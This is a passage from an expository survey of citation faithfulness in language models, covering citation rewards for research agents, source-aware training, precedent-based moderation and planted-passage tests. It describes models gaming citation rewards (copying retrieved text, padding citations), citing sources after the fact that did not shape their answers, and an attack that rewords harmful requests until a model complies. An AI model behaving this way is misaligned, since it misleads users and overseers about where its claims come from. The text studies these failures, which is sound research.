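Recall and precision are both averages. A model might write "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes" and cite passage A, which gives the date, passage B, which gives the number of lanes, and passage C, which names the engineer. The three passages together support the sentence, so recall is 1. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but removing either would leave the sentence only partly supported, so both count towards precision. C supports no part of the sentence, so precision is 2/3. If the model had cited only A and C, recall and precision would both be 0, even though A confirms the date.

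These are measures of citation correctness, not faithfulness, because the inference model sees only a statement and some passages.

### DR Tulu: a reward for supported claims

Researchers now use the same kind of measure to train deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports. Many open agents learned only from rewards for correct short answers, and they often leave out citations altogether. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) instead used long reports to train an 8-billion-parameter agent, first released in November 2025.

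The agent first learns to imitate about 16,000 worked examples, many written by GPT-5, and then trains with reinforcement learning. It writes several reports for each question, and training makes the reports that score above the group's average more likely. A judge model determines most of each score by applying a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that question. GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics from search results and keeps adding criteria as it compares the agent's reports. A new criterion can penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision.

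A separate citation reward is

*r* = 0.6 × *F*₁ + 0.4 × *V*

Each retrieved snippet has an identifier. *V* is the fraction of identifiers cited in the report that are valid, meaning they match a snippet the agent retrieved. Made-up identifiers lower *V*, and a report without citations scores 0.

*F*₁ measures how well citations support the claims, as rated by a judge. The judge gives each cited claim a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision of 1 or 0 for a relevant or irrelevant source. An uncited claim automatically gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 0 if the judge thinks it needed a citation and 1 if it didn't. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of its recall and precision, 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), and *F*₁ is the average score over all claims.

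| Claim in a short report | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Factual, but uncited | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linking sentence that needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average here is 0.67. If every identifier is valid, the citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. A report that cited real but irrelevant snippets for every claim would still score 0.4.

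This citation reward may matter less than its careful design suggests. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps of their main run. When they split a run into one branch with the reward and one without, the two performed about equally well. They attribute the agent's gains to the rubrics.

### DeepRubric: paying for format and number

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, adapted this reward for an agent of the same size. Their main change was to break a topic into a tree of sub-questions, with evidence for each, and write both the training question and its rubric from that tree. To test the rubrics, they replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The original scored higher than the corrupted version in 93.87% of pairs with the tree-based rubrics, compared with 86.80% with rubrics written from the question and a search.

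The total reward has several parts, and citations appear in three of them:

| Part of the reward | Share of the total | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 50% | Meeting the question's criteria |
| Judged support per claim | 12% | Sources that support their claims, scored as in DR Tulu |
| Citation format | 8% | Valid, meaningful, numerous and well-spread citations |
| Output format | 20% | Correct structure, with a fifth of this part for including citations at all |
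| Search | 10% | Making at least six valid tool calls |

The citation-format reward is

*Q*(0.7 + 0.1*d* + 0.2*n*)

*Q* is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet, multiplied by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least four words or similar units and at least 18 characters). The term *d* scores how citations are distributed through the report, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is higher when the citations span more of the text, are evenly spaced, and have an average position near the middle. The term *n* is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, capped at 1.

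Suppose two reports both have *Q* = 1. The first has two valid citations and a distribution score of 0.5. The second has six evenly spread valid citations and a distribution score of 1.

- First report: 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2/6 ≈ 0.82
- Second report: 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 6/6 = 1.0

The second report scores higher even if the question needed only two sources. This part carries only 8% of the weight, so a difference of 0.18 becomes about 0.015 in the total. But the training compares reports on the same question, so even that small difference can decide their order when the other parts of the score are nearly equal.

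Reinforcement learning greatly improved citation correctness on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. It raised the agent's citation precision from 83.9% to 91.5% and its recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Zhu and colleagues list DR Tulu's precision on the same benchmark as 65.3% before reinforcement learning and 90.6% after 1,000 steps.

### Why these rewards cannot detect use

An agent could run twice on the same question about a clinical trial. Both times, it could retrieve a snippet that gives the trial's enrollment as 412 patients, write that number in its report and cite the snippet. The number could come from the snippet in the first run but from the model's training in the second, where the model cites the snippet because it matches.

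Every term in both formulas has the same value for the two runs. In both, the identifier is valid, the snippet supports the claim, and the citation is in the same place. The search reward counts the agent's calls regardless of their effect, and the rubric judge reads only the report. Since the rewards are equal, training does not favor the first run. Distinguishing the runs would require a term that depends on something else, such as what the model writes when the snippet is missing.

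The order in which a model writes a citation and a claim also doesn't show whether the source shaped the claim. In DR Tulu, the tag that names the snippet opens before the claim, so the choice of source could shape the words that follow. But the model could equally have decided on the claim first and then chosen a snippet to match.

Still, these rewards probably encourage some reliance on sources. An 8-billion-parameter model does not store most of the details that a research report needs, so the easiest way to write a supported claim about an unfamiliar trial is to read the snippet. The incentive is weakest for facts that the model can produce from its training, correctly or not.

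### AttriCite: recovering a human author's citation

*AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different reward that doesn't require a judge model. It takes a sentence from a published paper, hides its single citation, and has a model search the Semantic Scholar index for the missing work. The model has five actions in which to search, inspect candidates and choose one. Its reward is 1 if it chooses the cited paper and 0 otherwise.

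Training a 4-billion-parameter model on only 350 passages raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 test passages from 2025 papers. A much larger open model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 72.0% without this training. Searching for each passage's first eight content words and taking the top result gave the right paper 35.5% of the time. Most of the gain from training came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the trained model's search results 68.1% of the time, up from 58.6% before training. When the right paper appeared, the model picked it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

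This reward is harder to earn with a source that merely looks suitable, because only one paper counts as correct. For the same reason, the reward is sometimes wrong, since another paper may support the sentence equally well. A match also doesn't prove that the cited paper supports the sentence. Choi and colleagues leave that check to a later stage and treat the author's choice as a proxy for the intended source.

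The reward also cannot teach a model to report its own reasons, because someone else wrote the sentence before the model began searching. This is the answer-then-search route, with a human supplying the answer. At best, the model learns which source that person would have named.

### Teaching a model to name its training documents

All these systems cite documents that a search has found. A model could instead name the training document from which it learned a fact, without searching. Ordinary training gives it little basis for doing so, because a document's text rarely comes with a stable name.

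Khalifa and colleagues tried to teach a model to cite the documents it had learned from, using a method called *source-aware training*. They built 100,000 short documents from the biographies of invented people and gave each an identifier made from the surnames in it. A document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston got the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". They first trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the documents with their identifiers inserted. The model then practised answering questions about half of the documents and adding the identifier to each answer. The researchers tested it on the other half.

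The position of the identifier mattered a great deal. When it appeared once, at the start or end of each document, the model could usually answer questions about the half of the documents left out of the citation practice, but it failed to cite them. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had tied the identifier to the whole document, while the test required recalling it from a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked, but made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing it only at the end worked too, if the model recited the rest of the document before naming the identifier. The researchers also had to include several copies of each document with the sentences shuffled.

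Real documents are less tidy than lists of birthdays and employers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, used Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Simply adding the title to each document, which they call *Passive Indexing*, barely worked, and repeating it after each fact did little better. Their alternative, *Active Indexing*, has another language model write practice material in two directions:

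- *From source to fact.* A question names a document and asks about something in it, and the answer gives the details.
- *From fact to source.* A question draws on related passages from several documents, and the answer names the right title after each statement.

The practice material was about seven times as long as the original documents. It raised citation precision for a 7-billion-parameter model on all four tests:

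| Source of the documents | Passive Indexing | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The largest gain, on scientific papers, was 30.2 percentage points. About two-thirds of the citations there still did not match the expected paper, although some of these may have named another paper that also supported the answer. The software restricts the model to titles in the collection, so even a wrong citation points to a real document.

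A model can memorise documents' titles without learning to cite them as sources for its own answers. In a separate test on the invented documents, extra repetition under Passive Indexing raised the model's accuracy at naming a document, given its full text, from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its accuracy at naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active Indexing reached 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

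*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu et al., 2026) attaches identifiers to whole datasets instead of documents, because developers usually remove or reweight data at that level. Each training example appears twice, once in its ordinary form and once with a trigger for "debug mode" at the start and its dataset's tag at the end. After training, a developer who adds the trigger gets an answer followed by a tag. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained with five datasets, covering subjects such as medical advice and hazardous knowledge, gave the right tag for about 96% of held-out questions.

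Developers can also make the model refuse questions like those in a particular dataset by putting that dataset's tag in the prompt. In tests, the model refused nearly all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others. But the model is only trained to refuse, and the dataset still influences its weights.

### Whether a learned identifier is evidence of cause

Each fact in the invented biographies occurs in exactly one document, so if the model correctly gives an invented person's employer and names that document, it very probably learned the fact there. This inference depends on how the researchers built the collection, and real collections often repeat facts. Before any indexing, Huang and colleagues' model already cited Wikipedia with 20.0% precision, partly because many Wikipedia titles are just the name of the topic. Such a citation may name a page that contains the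 fact even though the model learned it from many other documents.

The invented documents are a cleaner, though imperfect, test of whether a model's answers depend on the documents it cites. A model not trained on those documents still answered 24.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 31.9% after Active Indexing. Some correct answers therefore probably depend little on the cited document.

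Both teams' tests showed that the models had learned associations between facts and documents, rather than just guessing documents from the subject of the question. Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about people with the same surname and found almost no overlap in the model's candidate identifiers. Huang and colleagues ranked titles by their similarity to each question and answer. Precision was 55.9% when the right title was among the most similar, and still 40.0% when it was among the least similar.

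An association between a fact and a document is still weaker than a record of where an answer came from. In training, the model learns to predict a document's identifier from the question and the answer, neither of which contains information about which weights produced the answer. The model can therefore identify the source of an answer it did not produce. When Huang and colleagues gave it a question with the correct answer already filled in, it identified the right document 66.4% of the time, more often than for answers it had generated itself.

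The same problem is clearer in DebugLM. Mo and colleagues trained a separate model with 1 billion parameters to classify answers by dataset. It was right about 98% of the time, slightly more often than DebugLM, without access to the larger model's weights. A model can therefore name the dataset with high accuracy without any information about what caused the answer.

Mo and colleagues reply with a test in which the answer is a single letter. Methods that compare answers with the training data fail on this test, while DebugLM's accuracy stays high, so DebugLM can't be relying only on the style of the answer. But it also receives the question, and a question about a patient's symptoms points to the medical dataset whatever the answer is.

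The test can also count a dataset's tag as correct when that dataset didn't cause the answer. The held-out questions were never in the training data, so the "correct" dataset is the one from which the researchers drew the question, but the model may have known the answer before it saw any of the five datasets. For a developer tracing a harmful answer, the tag is a reasonable guess about which dataset to investigate first. Showing that the dataset caused the answer would require training the model without it.

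## Past rulings as grounds for contested judgments

Reasonable people disagree about whether a comment is too rude for a forum, or whether an assistant should answer a risky request. No document can confirm the answer to such questions the way it can confirm that a trial enrolled 412 patients. A model can still give grounds for its judgment by citing earlier rulings on similar cases, as courts do.

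According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court may have to follow an earlier ruling that it thinks was wrong, whereas a person who doubts an old decision will normally just reconsider it. A legal precedent therefore partly determines what the law is, in addition to providing evidence of the right answer.

### Following and distinguishing

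In the encyclopedia's example, a trustee, who manages property for another person, wrongly gives some of it away. A court rules that the recipient must return it because she (i) received trust property, (ii) received it in breach of trust, and (iii) did not pay for it. Later courts must *follow* this ruling in cases that are the same in all relevant respects.

Suppose a later recipient also paid nothing but used the property as security for a loan before learning of the breach. A court may *distinguish* the earlier case and let her keep the property because she relied on the gift. The new ruling must retain the three original factors and still produce the original result on the original facts.

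Deciding which similarities between cases are relevant can be difficult. In a famous case, someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. That ruling might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if carelessly made. Lawyers look for the answer in the court's reasoning, but a moderation log that records only "keep" or "remove" has no reasoning to consult.

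To use precedent as lawyers do, a model would have to find cases that share the relevant facts, let those cases change its decision, and identify when a difference in the facts justifies a different result.

There is good evidence that models can follow a precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the appeal of a war crimes conviction, along with one of two real tribunal rulings that supported opposite outcomes. They also varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which should make no legal difference. Only the precedent significantly changed how often the model upheld the conviction. With a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs.

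An earlier experiment gave the same appeal to 31 US federal judges. Only about 40% of those who saw that combination upheld the conviction. Sympathy swayed the judges overall, yet none mentioned it in their written reasons. Posner and Saran gave the model only one precedent at a time, though, so it never had to choose between precedents.

Distinguishing seems harder. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) defines a *distinction* as a fact that weakens the comparison with a precedent. The fact either helped the winner of the old case and is missing from the new one, or helps the side that lost before and appears only in the new case. A distinction is *significant* if nothing else in the new case makes up for it.

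GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other models tested were good at listing distinctions between cases, but they found the exact set of significant ones in only 11% to 34% of 253 problems. Any omission or extra item counted as a failure, and newer models may do better. Still, a model that lists every difference between two cases may not identify which ones should change the result.

### Case Law Grounding: deciding by a vote of precedents

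Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turn legal practice into a procedure that either a person or a language model can carry out:

1. *Retrieve.* The system converts the new case and all past cases into vectors and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. *Select.* The person or model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply.
3. *Decide.* The most common outcome among the selected precedents becomes the decision. If there is a tie, the outcome of the closest tied precedent wins.

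If the selector chooses no precedents, the procedure treats all the retrieved cases as tied. The closest one determines the decision, even though the selector rejected it.

Chen and Zhang tested this on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, where the correct answer was what the moderators had actually done. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, where the correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups, either people who had only seen toxic posts or people who had also been targets of them. The human participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 paid survey workers, and the language model was GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, other decisions used the communities' written rules or the original rating guidelines.

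| Task and group | Gain over written rules, people | Gain over written rules, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Moderation, r/Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Moderation, r/Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Moderation, r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

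Reading the cases was not enough to produce these gains. After selecting precedents, the human participants also gave their own decisions, which didn't have to match the vote. In the first four groups, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than those made with written rules. People could apparently pick useful precedents and then fail to follow them. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, a forum for judging personal conflicts, where participants' own decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with the rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's lenient moderation made the difference.

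Because the vote is binding, the selected precedents determine the decision by design, much as the neighbours did in the loan example. The selection is less transparent, because GPT-4 Turbo's input included each past case's outcome when it assessed whether the case was relevant. It could therefore have favoured cases that supported the result it was already likely to give, which the experiments did not test for.

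### When written rules do as well

A larger and more recent test found no advantage for cases. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and asked models to identify the harmful ones. The models received either Bluesky's detailed policy or examples of posts that its moderation service had labelled. Using examples nearly tripled the cost, and on randomly chosen posts the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples on *F*₁, a measure that combines precision and recall.

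Models also did better with typical examples of each kind of violation than with the precedents most similar to the post under review, which led them to flag too many posts. The selection of examples may partly explain this. The researchers retrieved ten similar posts for each type of violation but took their ten safe examples from a fixed collection. A borderline post therefore appeared beside many similar posts that the service had labelled as harmful and no similar ones that it had left alone.

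Two differences between the studies could explain their results. Chen and Zhang took their precedents and correct answers from the same moderators or raters, so following precedent was a good way to match those answers. Majumdar and colleagues took the examples from Bluesky's service and the correct answers from their own team, which judged about 16% of a sample of the service's labelled posts to be safe. They also let the model make the final decision instead of taking a vote. Precedents seem most useful when the goal is to decide as a particular group has decided before.

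For sensitive requests, the evidence comes mainly from small models. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained models to reason about harmful requests with either detailed safety rules or a short code plus illustrative cases. They then attacked the models with a program that repeatedly rewords a request to get the model to comply. The attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 38.0% of the time after training with rules and 30.5% after training with cases. For a second model, the rates were closer, at 79.9% and 78.6%. The case-trained models also refused fewer harmless requests than the rule-trained ones.

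Reinforcement learning further lowered the attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B, to 20.4%. The reward was −1 for complying with a harmful request, 0 for refusing without reasoning and 1 for refusing with reasoning. It did not depend on whether the reasoning used a case. The rules were also much longer than the short code, so the benefit may have come partly from shortening the instructions.

### Building a store of cases

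Moderators set precedents as they work, but an AI developer may have none for a new kind of request. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to create precedents and illustrates it with requests for legal advice.

They began with 33 *seed cases*, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company asks what its legal strategy should include. The company has millions of users, sells their data, and runs advertisements. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and which facts, or *key dimensions*, their views depended on. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether any users are minors, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

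GPT-4 then wrote variations of each seed case along these dimensions. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it independently, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public can edit the variations and rate five possible responses to each: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They score how appropriate each response is and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question.

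These variations could help show which differences between cases are relevant. If people approve an answer in one version of a case and reject it in another that differs only in the user's age, age is probably relevant. But the method can only test differences that the experts thought to vary. Feng and colleagues describe the process and some example cases but leave testing the repository with language models to future work.

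### The case for cases over principles

The main alternative is to give the model written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges possible answers against a list of principles, and training favours the answers that comply. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this approach with Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should read past decisions in the way that fits them and shows them in the best moral light. He compares case-based methods with the work of Cass Sunstein, who argues that lawyers mostly reason by analogy from particular cases.

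Sunstein argues that people with different values may never agree on a theory of fairness, but they can often agree on how to decide a particular case and on a modest reason for it. He calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. For example, people might agree that an online service should treat children differently from adults without agreeing on why.

Cases also contain detail that principles lack. A model told to be "fair" has to rely on its training data for the meaning of the word, and developers can't easily predict which meaning it will use. A set of cases shows what the people who decided them meant by fairness in particular situations.

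There is some evidence against the claim that people agree on cases more readily than on reasons. Majumdar and colleagues had two of their team members review posts that two models had judged differently. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the reviewers agreed 60% of the time about which model had better support from the policy, but only 40% of the time about which had made the better decision. Two reviewers judging deliberately difficult posts can't settle the question, but people may agree least about outcomes in the cases where a precedent would be most useful.

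### Objections and replies

*A selective choice of precedents can support either result.* Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so a judge who wants a particular outcome can look for an analogy that supports it. Sunstein replies that broad principles leave judges even more freedom. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state to sterilise a woman against her will. Sunstein thinks Justice Holmes started from a sweeping idea of the public welfare and added analogies afterwards to justify the result.

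The example also supports the objection, because it shows precedents being used to rationalize a decision after it was made on other grounds. Sunstein's reply works only if the judge considers *all* the relevant precedents, and a reader who sees just the cited ones can't tell whether the judge did. This makes selective citing harder to catch than the invented court cases found in some legal filings, since every cited ruling is real. Sunstein later conceded that analogy needs some theory of which similarities matter.

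Past rulings can conflict, as when two moderators rule differently on nearly identical comments. Case Law Grounding handles this by counting votes, which gives a definite answer but ignores why the rulings differ. *CHAIRO* (2026) instead has a model infer a rule from similar cases and their outcomes, and a reviewer can then dispute that rule.

Written rules don't avoid the problem either. When two models in Majumdar and colleagues' study reached different decisions, they tended to cite different parts of the same policy. Caputo proposes combining the two approaches, using higher principles to settle conflicts and decided cases to show what those principles mean.

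*Someone must choose the judges.* Experts in *Case Repositories* decide which facts can vary, and they do so before the public sees any cases. Caputo objects that this excludes everyone else's views. He proposes that members of the public choose principles, rule on cases that a model generates from them, and explain their rulings. If people reached the same ruling from different principles, it would count as an incompletely theorized agreement.

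Someone has to write principles too, and when Anthropic gathered them from about 1,000 members of the public, the majority's choices prevailed over the minority's. Cases at least make it practical for each community to keep its own precedents, as the Reddit communities did in Chen and Zhang's experiment. But someone still has to decide who belongs to the community, and a vote among precedents can override a minority just as a vote on principles can.

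### Two precedents that point opposite ways

Suppose a gaming forum has to rule on a new comment: "The lead designer is a clown. This patch ruined the game." The system retrieves two past rulings. Moderators removed "The community manager is a clown. Everyone message her until she quits" (distance 0.2 from the new comment) and kept "This studio is run by clowns. The patch ruined the game" (distance 0.3).

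| Fact | Manager comment (removed) | Studio comment (kept) | New comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singles out one person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calls for harassment | Yes | No | No |
| Criticises the game | No | Yes | Yes |

A model could remove the new comment and cite the manager ruling, because both comments insult one employee. It could also keep the comment and cite the studio ruling, because both mock the developers while complaining about the patch. Either citation would look reasonable alone. Under Case Law Grounding, the result depends on which cases the model selects:

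| Selected as precedents | Decision |
|---|---|
| Manager ruling only | Remove |
| Studio ruling only | Keep |
| Both | Remove (a tie, and the manager ruling is closer) |
| Neither | Remove (the manager ruling is closer) |

An overseer should therefore see every retrieved case, along with the model's reason for each rejection. If the model cites only the studio ruling, the overseer can ask why the manager ruling doesn't apply. "The new comment doesn't call for harassment" would be a relevant answer, while "the new comment is about a designer" would not.

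The overseer can also ask the model to state its rule and check that rule against both past rulings, as the legal limits on distinguishing require. "Remove all insults" fails because it would have removed the studio comment. "Remove insults that single out one person" and "remove insults only when they call for harassment" both fit the rulings, but the first removes the new comment and the second keeps it. The precedents therefore don't settle whether an insult to one employee is acceptable without a call for harassment. A moderator has to decide that, and the decision can then serve as a precedent.

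An overseer can test whether a stated reason matters by changing the relevant fact and running the model again. For example, if the model's stated reason for removing the comment "the lead designer is a clown" is that it singles out one person, the overseer can change the comment to "the designers are clowns". If the model still removes it, the stated reason probably did not decide the original case, although another reason may have been enough to justify removal.

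Hiding past outcomes while the model selects precedents would make it harder for the model to choose them for their results, but it would also hide information that lawyers legitimately use. If the moderators had *kept* the manager comment despite its call for harassment, that ruling would be a strong reason to keep the milder new comment. A model that selects different precedents when the outcomes change is therefore not necessarily cheating, and the overseer would need to look at its reasons.

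## Experiments that change the retrieved documents

Researchers can also test a citation by editing the documents a model retrieved and running the model again. Adding words to a document shows how the model chooses what to cite. Altering a fact or deleting a passage gives evidence about where the answer came from.

### Four words that moved a citation

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that was asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight* and given five passages by a search component. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, an encyclopedia article about Ledger that confirms it. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of the cartoon summary and ran the model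 again. It gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

This is the planted-passage test. Khan and Bhuyan's version has three steps:

1. *Answer.* The model answers from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. *Plant.* The researchers take four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
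3. *Rerun.* The model answers again with the same prompt. The researchers find the new sentence that best matches the original one and check whether it cites the edited passage.

Wallat and colleagues devised the test and first ran it on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They planted short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", in three kinds of document:

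| Document that received the words | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A relevant document that the answer had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the answer had cited for something else | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the original statement. The rate was probably higher for relevant documents because they already discussed the same subject, so a few extra words were enough to make them look like a source.

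### Subtracting the rate without planting

A model might have cited the edited passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which it does so when they plant nothing:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. These are the results for relevant passages that the answer had not cited:

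| Dataset | With planted words | Without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 (0%) | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | 0 of 319 (0%) | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) | 0 of 433 (0%) | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) | 0 of 864 (0%) | 2.9% |

The zeros follow from the design. Deleting the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage for the sentence in question, which is why the researchers had chosen the passage.

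The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and produces longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains RAGTruth's lower rate, but the rates vary enough across datasets that a figure from one does not describe a model in general.

When the researchers planted words in a passage borrowed from another question, the attributable rates were somewhat lower, ranging from 2.1% to 10.8%. This experiment needed new control runs because the borrowed passage was itself a change. Without planted words, the four models cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

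Subtracting the rate without planting mattered most when the edited passage was one that the answer had already cited for a different sentence. When the researchers counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the raw rate was 79% to 90%. Without planting, the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the answer cited. The high raw rate was therefore an artefact of the selection, not evidence of post-rationalization. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, a difference of minus 15.9 points. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%, though only RAGTruth, at 10.6%, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

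This artefact probably doesn't explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found, since they looked for citations of the same statement. The missing control is also unlikely to explain the gap between their 57% and Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0%, because the control rate for relevant but uncited documents is zero whenever a model gives the same answer to the same input. The two studies used different models, planted different words and counted different cases, so neither figure is a typical rate for citing systems.

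### Whether a moved citation is an unfaithful one

Khan and Bhuyan measured how often four copied words can move a citation. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The model's first citation, of the article about Heath Ledger, may have been faithful even though the copied words moved it.

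They also acknowledge that citing the cartoon summary could count as following instructions, because their prompt restricts the model to the numbered passages and, after the edit, the summary contains words from the answer. They have not checked by hand how many cases fit this alternative interpretation.

Whether it is plausible to call the citation a mistake depends on the planted words. "Heath Ledger plays the" stops before naming a role, and the cartoon summary never mentions the film. The article about Ledger was clearly the better source, and the model could cite only one. If the four words had been "Heath Ledger played Joker", the edited passage would have supported much of the claim, and it would be harder to call the citation a mistake.

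The edit may also change how the model reaches its answer. On the second run, the model might take the name from the planted words, which would make the new citation faithful to that run. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes this doesn't happen, and that checking the assumption would require looking at the model's internal states.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models use a supplied passage even when they don't need it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) trained classifiers to judge whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the text. However, they were less accurate when the answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, which is close to what planting does.

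Passing the test does not prove faithfulness either. A model could answer from memory, then search for a supporting passage carefully enough that planted phrases never mislead it. The test is good at detecting citations that depend on shared wording, but it misses this kind of post-rationalization.

### Rewarding correct answers does not fix citations

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. R-Search also earns rewards for steps in its search. None of these rewards depends on citations, unlike the reward for supported claims in DR Tulu. The table gives the attributable rates for relevant, uncited passages:

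| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably better than the original model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant when the researchers planted words in borrowed passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

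The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On Natural Questions, it would probably have detected a drop from 14% to 7%, but could easily have missed a drop to 12%. On QAMPARI, where the original model's rate was only 9.1%, a 7-point drop would have left a rate of about 2%.

The comparison also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents normally run several searches of their own. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Training might improve citations in ways that only appear when an agent chooses its own sources. The study had no version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

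Still, the rewards would lead one to expect this result, since an agent that gives the right answer with the wrong citation loses no reward. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty during training. The system would plant words from the agent's answer in an uncited passage, run the agent again, and lower its reward if the citation moved to that passage. This wouldn't need a judge model, but they have not tried it.

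The test always puts the stray words at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring them there. Varying their position would make that harder. The penalty would still not discourage an agent from answering from memory and then finding a good source.

### Changing a fact instead of adding words

The false-fact test, in which Abbas and colleagues replaced a fact in the passages and checked which version the model repeated, looks more directly at where the answer came from. Its results depend on how believable the false fact is. The researchers moved dates by different amounts and measured how often two models kept to the original date:

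| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change probably gives the best estimate of how often these models answer from memory when nothing in the document looks wrong.

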